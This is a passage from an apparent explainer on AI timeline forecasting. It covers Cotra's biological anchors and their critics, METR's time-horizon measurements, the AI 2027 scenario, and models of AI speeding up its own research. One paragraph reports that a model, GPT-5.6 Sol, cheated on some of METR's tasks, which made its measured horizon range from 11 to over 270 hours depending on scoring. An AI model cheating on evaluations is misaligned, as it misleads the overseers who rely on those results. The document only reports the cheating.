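| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, or a billion seconds. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is 10²⁴ operations. Cotra thought this far too low, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and settled on a much higher median. The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animals with neurons since the first ones appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

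The neural-network anchors come from a calculation about machine learning:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, or three to four words of easy reading. Cotra set the first factor to match the brain. The number of examples rises with the size of the model. The last factor, the horizon length, is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, the horizon may be the length of the sentence. For a skill whose results take months to appear, it is much longer. The short anchor covers horizons of up to 1,000 subjective seconds, the medium one up to a million (about 12 days) and the long one up to a billion. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest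 source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the human genome has bytes.

### From FLOP to a probability by year

Cotra used three trends to estimate when a developer could afford the training run. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the FLOP required every 2 to 3.5 years. The probability that training is affordable in a given year is the share of her weighted distribution of FLOP requirements that lies below the amount a developer could buy that year.

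The model gives a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She had put most of her effort into the compute requirement and much less into the three trends. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, her distribution for the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. When she posted the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux".

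### A worked example

Suppose that a transformative model needs 10³⁴ FLOP with the algorithms of 2025, which is close to the medium-horizon anchor after five years of algorithmic progress at Cotra's rate. A $1 billion run in 2025 buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the price Cotra later projected, which Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Reaching 10³⁴ FLOP from there takes 21.3 doublings of training compute.

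Falling prices supply 0.4 doublings a year, rising spending 0.5 and better algorithms, if they halve the requirement every 2.5 years, another 0.4. The wait is therefore

21.3 / (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 16.4 years,

and the crossing comes in 2041. The next table changes only the rate of algorithmic progress. The second row is roughly the rate in the study that Cotra mainly relied on, and the rows below it cover later estimates.

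| Yearly gain from algorithms | Wait in years | Crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 16.4 | 2041 |
| 1.7 times | 12.8 | 2038 |
| 3 times | 8.6 | 2034 |
| 6 times | 6.1 | 2031 |
| 16 times | 4.4 | 2029 |
| 60 times | 3.1 | 2028 |

By comparison, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the first row's date by only two and a half years.

The example omits Cotra's cap on the total gain from algorithms, which for the medium-horizon anchor was a factor of 1,000 below the 2020 requirement. With that cap, algorithmic progress of 3 times a year would lower the requirement to 3 × 10³¹ in a little over five years and then stop. Hardware and spending would have to close the rest of the gap, and the crossing would come in 2039 instead of 2034. Correcting Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress but keeping her cap therefore barely changes the forecast.

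### Cotra's revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it arrives by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Part of the change came from correcting the price of computing. Newer chips were two to three times better than the one she had used, large companies paid less than the rental price, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity. Together, these meant that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computing as she had assumed. In the worked example, this moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier.

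Most of the shift came from requiring less of the model. Cotra had originally envisioned one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Her 2040 date therefore depends on AI speeding up its own development, which the original spreadsheet did not model. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made short horizons more plausible.

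### Whether biology says anything about engineering

Yudkowsky rejected the method. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use energy too differently from brains for that comparison to be useful, and he argued that they use computation just as differently. Moravec had already tried this method in 1988, and the hardware he expected by about 2010 arrived without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought that substituting the computation needed to train a brain for the computation needed to run one repeated Moravec's mistake.

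He also thought the error had a predictable direction. Researchers look for the most efficient way to get a result, so over thirty years they would probably find one that makes today's methods look wasteful. He argued that assuming a steady decline in the compute needed for a fixed task doesn't capture this. He thought a halving every two to three years had an absurd implication, that the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that did it a decade later.

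Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still defended the report. The title of his essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* summarizes his defence. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objects that Yudkowsky wrongly presents the report as assuming that transformative AI will come from modern machine-learning methods. Karnofsky treats the date when training one enormous model by brute force becomes affordable as a soft upper limit, because AI would come sooner if somebody found a cheaper method.

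The defence is reasonable, but it makes the forecast less informative about early dates, because a soft upper limit of 2050 is compatible with arrival in 2030. Many readers also took the median as a best guess, as Cotra did in 2020. Yudkowsky was vaguer about dates. He offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 account of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

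### Which inputs were wrong

In 2026 the same blog published another post on the subject, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox checked Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model against Epoch AI's data and projections. The key quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while Crox's figure is 10.7.

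| Yearly growth | Expected | Crox's figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. The forecasts of spending growth and hardware prices were fairly close, but neither forecaster allowed for longer training runs.

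The big error began with Cotra's main source, a 2020 study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute, which meant that the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a still slower rate for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model that nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where most of the gains have already been made, and AlexNet's task had become easy by 2019.

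The true rate is still disputed, with published estimates of about 3, about 6, and 16 to 60 times a year. Cotra's reason for caution applies most strongly to the highest estimate. Matching an old result with less compute is easier than reaching a new one, because developers know the result is possible and can often copy the method. A rate based on how fast others catch up could therefore badly overstate progress towards a system nobody has built.

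The growth of raw compute is less contentious, though estimates still differ. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 times a year for the largest models, higher than the 3.6 in Crox's comparison, which includes projections. Training Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. Three years of fivefold growth from there gives about 3 × 10²⁶ in 2025, less than a tenth of the compute in the worked example's billion-dollar run. So the example probably starts too high and grows too slowly. If it starts from 3 × 10²⁶ instead, with compute growing 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, the crossing moves from 2041 to 2031. At those rates, the lower start delays the crossing by less than a year.

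More cautious forecasters also made mistakes. Hadshar put inputs from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, into Cotra's model and got a median of about 2090. In 2022, these superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that the most expensive run had already passed that figure in 2023.

Crox found that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 when Epoch AI's numbers replace the original ones. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats this as a success for the method, because correcting one or two inputs brings the forecast into line with current expectations. But this agreement is weak evidence, since current expectations could also be wrong. Nobody can test the most uncertain input, the compute requirement, until someone builds a transformative model.

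The model can also produce very different dates depending on its inputs. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing Cotra's inputs with his own estimates at the time and getting a median of about 2030. A critic answered that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 as easily as 2050, the date may come from the forecaster's intuition. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but entered single values for the trends in price and algorithms. The table of algorithmic rates supports this, since the crossing moves by 13 years between its first and last rows.

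Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was probably too late. Developers improved deep learning much faster than Cotra had assumed, and so far that is enough to explain the error without the new paradigm Yudkowsky thought might replace deep learning.

### Money, chips and power

Compute can't keep growing at this speed for long. If training compute grows 3.6 to 5 times a year while its price halves every 2.5 years, the cost of the largest run must grow roughly 2.7 to 3.8 times a year. Longer runs can account for some of the increase, but several superforecasters thought runs of more than a few months were unwise. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so Cotra's ceiling of 1% is about $300 billion. Spending would grow from $1 billion to that ceiling in four to six years. Starting from $100 million would add only about two years.

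Chip supply and electricity would become limits at about the same time. Matching the two largest AI sites would take 2.1 million H100 chips, which draw 1.5 gigawatts at 700 watts each. If energy efficiency improves as fast as the price of computing falls, power use would also have to grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.8 each year. In four to six years, sites like these would need as much electricity as the United States uses now. Chip production would have to grow at the same pace, or the largest developers would have to take a growing share of it. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the slowdown will probably start well before demand reaches these extremes. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that compute growth will start slowing after about four years, or around 2029.

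Cotra noted in 2022 that the yearly chance of transformative AI is highest while spending is rising fast, and falls if the boom ends without producing it. In the worked example with the later growth rates, a requirement ten times larger delays the crossing by about ten months. Once spending grows only as fast as the economy, the same increase delays it by about a year and a half, even if algorithms still improve threefold each year. Algorithmic progress may slow too, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. At Cotra's original rate of algorithmic progress, the delay would be about four years.

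## Forecasts from the measured performance of AI systems

Compute is an input, so a forecast based on it depends on a guess about how much compute a given ability requires. Since 2025, forecasters have also been able to measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

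In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explains that it chose task length as its measure because AI agents seemed to have most of the skills and knowledge needed for single steps but often failed to string many steps together.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that these professionals have an average of about five years' relevant experience but little context for each task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, though somebody who already knew the code might be much quicker.

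An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human t minutes:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b].

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t = h, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the t at which P = 0.8, which works out to h / 4^(1/b). (This curve compares tasks of different lengths at one moment. It is separate from logistic growth over time.)

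*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the first version of the suite. Those figures imply that b is about 0.81, which gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds on the same curve. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The calculation shows why the AI critic Marcus calls 50% a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

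A system with a two-hour horizon can have a chance of success well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From three minutes to sixteen hours

The first five rows of the table come from METR (2026), which re-estimated older models on a larger suite of 228 tasks.

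| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
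| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the suite's reliable range |

A March correction by METR (2026) lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the 2025 figures may be slightly too high.

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a year, those rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively. Many people use a round figure of four months, which multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year.

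Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Even so, forecasts based on the older trend have underestimated progress. In January 2026, the trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, because recent growth might be faster. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

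A forecast based on a related measure was further off. A group that tests how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning used data up to April 2026 to predict a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already has a horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the model is near the limit of what the test can measure.

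The fast pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. While that share is small, a developer can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget. After that, this spending can grow only about as fast as the budget.

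### A working month and a working year

Projecting the horizon uses the same formula as Bostrom's hardware forecast. From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month of 167 hours and 7.0 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
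| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 196 days | 22 months (January 2028) | 45 months (December 2029) |

The forecast date depends as much on the choice of threshold as on the slope. Using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest delays the forecast date for the working-month threshold by a year. Raising the threshold from a working month to a working year delays the date by 10, 14 or 23 months, depending on the row.

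The threshold also depends on the success rate required and the human used for comparison. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so reaching a given horizon at 80% success takes two more doublings. It also cites an estimate that an expert in a task's particular field might be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. At ten times the speed, a year of the expert's work would take the testers 20,000 hours, which adds another 3.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, the two changes together move the forecast date for a horizon of one working year from July 2028 to April 2030.

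A system could reach any of these thresholds without being superintelligent. One that finishes half of all year-long software projects would be extremely useful, but it might still lack the scientific creativity and social skills that Bostrom includes in his definition of superintelligence.

The dates also assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It did not use a logistic curve because the data had no sign of a slowdown, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimate of where growth levels off.

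### Why the newest measurements are the weakest

METR has very few tasks at the top of its scale. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even below that limit, the interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

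Cheating makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on its tasks. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is longer than a working month, and the lowest is below the horizon of Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, the difference due to scoring equals a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

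The human times also contain errors, but these affect the estimated growth rate of the time horizons less than their estimated length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a projected date by about five months at a four-month doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the doubling time could be wrong as well, but this possible bias has not been tested.

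A more basic problem is that each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

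Most of the improvement from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came in that easy stretch, which makes any doubling time that includes it misleadingly short. The later rise from Sonnet's one hour to Mythos Preview's sixteen took about 13 months, or just over three months per doubling, and all of it was on the part of the scale where longer tasks really are harder. The easy stretch therefore can't explain the recent speed, though that speed does depend on the least reliable point in the series.

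Some critics reject human time as a measure of difficulty altogether. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complains that METR assembled its tasks with great care but built on a flawed premise. One task, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. A task can take a long time because it is tedious or because it needs a new idea, and there is no reason to expect these to be equally hard for AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR drew its human testers from a small and biased sample of its own peers. These are good reasons to distrust the literal claim that a system "can do 16-hour tasks", but they are weaker objections to the trend, because a fixed set of tasks can still show that each model is better than the last.

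### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, whereas real work usually depends on context, other people and judgement about what counts as a good result. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, with rougher data. METR reports similar exponential trends there but very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single date for "AI that can do a month of work" therefore leaves out wide differences between occupations.

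In November 2026, METR extended its tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. In their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

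OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents succeed at tasks in its own researchers' work. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are far below what a 16-hour benchmark horizon would suggest. They also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

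Fitting METR's kind of curve to those two pairs of figures gives a rough time horizon for real research. At 50% success, the horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling in five months. At 80% success, it rose only from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% result needs caution because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, and because OpenAI's staff may have given harder work to better models. But the two results fit together if agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing too often at short ones.

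Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the fuller data. He estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. If the gap were a fixed factor of 40, forecasts for real work would move back by 5.3 doublings, or 21 months at four months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that horizons on real work are growing more slowly than the benchmark trend and that no fixed delay is enough.

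### A broader index with no finish line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of these problems by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. When one test becomes too easy, harder ones can still measure progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

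The highest ECI score has risen steadily, by 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch AI. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Marcus used the ECI to argue against the alarm over Mythos Preview, which was close to the trend despite its record time horizon.

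The ECI and time horizons agree better than that suggests. Naam notes that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year therefore means a doubling every 4.3 months, and a rise of 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. Linear growth in the ECI thus corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, with a doubling time close to the usual four months. This agreement is only partial confirmation, because models that do well on one coding benchmark tend to do well on others, regardless of how they perform in real work.

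The ECI is less useful than the time horizon for forecasting dates, because nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get. A time horizon of one working month at least has a meaning outside the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

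### From a coding milestone to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has produced the most detailed forecast based on METR's measurements. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

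The first of the forecast's two parts estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do the coding of a company's best engineer much faster, and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. One method extrapolates the growth of METR's time horizon until it reaches a threshold for such a coder. Another starts from the date when AI would master a set of machine-learning tasks and adds time for everything those tasks leave out, such as large codebases and work without quick feedback.

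The time-horizon trend supports only the first part of the forecast. In the second part, superhuman coders help to produce an AI that is better than the best human researchers, which in turn helps to produce superintelligence. The estimated length of each step is the time human researchers would need without AI, divided by how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people ten years takes one year at a tenfold speed-up. In the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, which requires the speed-up to become enormous within months.

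The group's successor model, the *AI Futures Model* of December 2025, follows the same overall path but models it as one continuous process. In this model, AI first automates coding, then the judgement about which experiments to run, and finally improves itself to superintelligence. Because the model tracks compute and researchers throughout, AI can speed up research a little before it automates all coding, and a shortage of compute can slow progress.

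### Doublings that keep getting shorter

*AI 2027* gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose that the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months,

which never exceeds 10D however large n is. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

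Getting from 15 minutes to a working year takes 13 doublings. That is 58 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months, and 33 months with the shrinking doublings. In a long critique of the model published in June 2025, the blogger titotal, a physicist, pointed out that such a curve depends little on what AI can do today. In the example, if the starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, under one second, the working year would still arrive after 41 months, a delay of only seven or eight months. With constant doublings, the delay would be 45 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shrinkage.

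titotal also argued that the authors had little evidence for this shape, that it fitted the historical horizons poorly, and that parts of the code did not match the written description. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, acknowledged several mistakes and corrected the model. He defended the shape itself. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks should be easier than going from one week to two, he argued, because somebody who can manage a year-long project already has most of the skills for a longer one. And an AI that matches humans at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches.

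Lifland's argument gives a good reason to expect doubling times to shorten eventually, but it doesn't establish when or by how much. METR's comparison of curves supports titotal on the data up to March 2025, and the data since then don't show who is right. Four doublings from Sonnet's one hour should have taken 18 months at a constant 4.5 months each, or about 15 and a half if each doubling after the first took 10% less time than the one before. They took about 13 months, which is faster than either prediction, but a constant doubling time of just over three months would fit that result as well as shrinking doubling times would.

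### Revisions and grades

If Naam's figure of four hours for Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon is right, AI reached that level in early 2026, only a few months later than the steepest line on the *AI 2027* chart. Progress had seemed much further behind the scenario in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter in tdo's discussion noted that the line reached four hours by the end of 2025, and could not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year.

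The group's dates have moved in both directions. The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the previous model had, mainly because the group no longer expected AI to speed up research as much before then. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier after the faster growth in time horizons. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but shifts of this size within a year show that the model's dates are uncertain by at least several years.

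The authors have also graded the scenario by comparing actual progress with predicted progress on measures such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench. In the comments on tdo's post, another reader recalled that the best SWE-bench score was about 64% when *AI 2027* came out and that the scenario had it at 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual score reached 75%, a gain of 11 points instead of the expected 21, or about half the forecast pace. Across their measures, the authors put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the forecast pace. They got about 75% when they repeated the comparison with data from 2026.

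If everything in the *AI 2027* scenario happened at 75% of the predicted speed, counting from April 2025, superhuman coders would arrive in November 2027 and superintelligence about a year later. At 65%, the dates would be March 2028 and May 2029. These extrapolations are generous because the early part of the scenario mostly continues existing trends, while its extreme claims concern what happens after AI automates coding. Nobody can check those claims yet.

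A single grade also averages very different results. Naam calculates that the original scenario overstates, by more than a hundredfold, the length of real research tasks that AI can do, although its authors had warned that benchmark and real-world times might differ. Zvi estimates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's speedup of research at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. That comparison uses METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

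## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

No measured trend covers the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Forecasters who expect this step to be quick assume that AI systems will take over AI research and greatly speed it up. The size of the speedup depends on how hard further improvements are to find and how much of the work is thinking.

### Good's argument

In 1965, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because it could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity and designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

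The conclusion doesn't follow from those premises alone, because they imply that the machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 50 points higher on some scale of ability, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never reaches 100 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good on these grounds in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something other than intelligence.

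Good's definition only requires a machine to outdo any single person, but the machine also has to outdo the thousands of people who already design machines together.

### Speed without better thinking

Bostrom's "weak superintelligence", a human-level AI on faster hardware, needs no improvement in software. If processor speed doubles every 18 months, then after six years, or four doublings, the AI thinks 16 times as fast and does a year's thinking in 23 days.

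The faster system still fails at any problem that the original could not solve even with unlimited time. It also has to wait for the outside world. If half the time in a research project goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, thinking 16 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.9 times as fast.

In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom suggested that once somebody had a human brain running as software, they might improve its architecture so that it thinks better as well as faster. He also pointed out that developers could copy a skill from one AI to another without repeating the training, which nobody can do with people.

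In the simplest version of Bostrom's case, human engineers set the pace of chip improvement. The AI gets faster as chips improve, but it doesn't speed up their development.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, added that feedback twenty years after Good. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, compared AI with the whole community of computer scientists instead of a single person. Let c be the size of that community, counting both people and machines, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and s the yearly spending on AI researchers. He assumed that

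dc/dt = s · x, and growth rate of x = a · c.

The first equation means that money buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second means that a community twice as large makes computing power per dollar grow twice as fast. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = s + a(c² − 1)/2,

which reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending.

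In 1985 he guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million. If that cost halved every four years, 10,000 such machines, the number he took to match the human community, would cost about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then make s equal to 0.1, and the "infinity point" would come about 11 years later, in 2036. Growth is slow for most of that time. The community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size, but only about another year to reach a hundred times. With a tenth of the spending, the infinity point comes after 21 years.

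Solomonoff thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely, though he did not expect infinite growth. The dates also hold only if somebody has already written the software. He thought the necessary general theory of problem solving could take one to fifty years to develop.

His model doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that a given number of researchers always produces the same growth rate, but the semiconductor industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep chip density growing at a steady rate. He also thought that many minds inside one machine would be much more productive than the same number of separate scientists, because they could share ideas in full detail. Recent models usually assume instead that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

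### Why everything turns on r

The recent models mostly study software, because developers can run better software on the chips they already have. Let A be software efficiency and R research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ is below 1 when extra researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and k is a constant.

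Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β).

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this comparison as the returns to research, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for an explosion.

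Historical data can help to estimate r even though people did the research. For software to improve at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise in step with A^β, so A doubles r = λ/β times each time R doubles. Chip density doubled about 25 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips was roughly 6. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. It would have prevented an explosion in chip density only if each doubling of density had needed more than a doubling of research effort.

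The table shows one case on each side of the line. In both, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month.

| | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Time to improve 1,000-fold | 7.5 months | 17 months |
| Time to improve a million-fold | 11 months | 64 months |
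| Time to infinity | 15 months | never |

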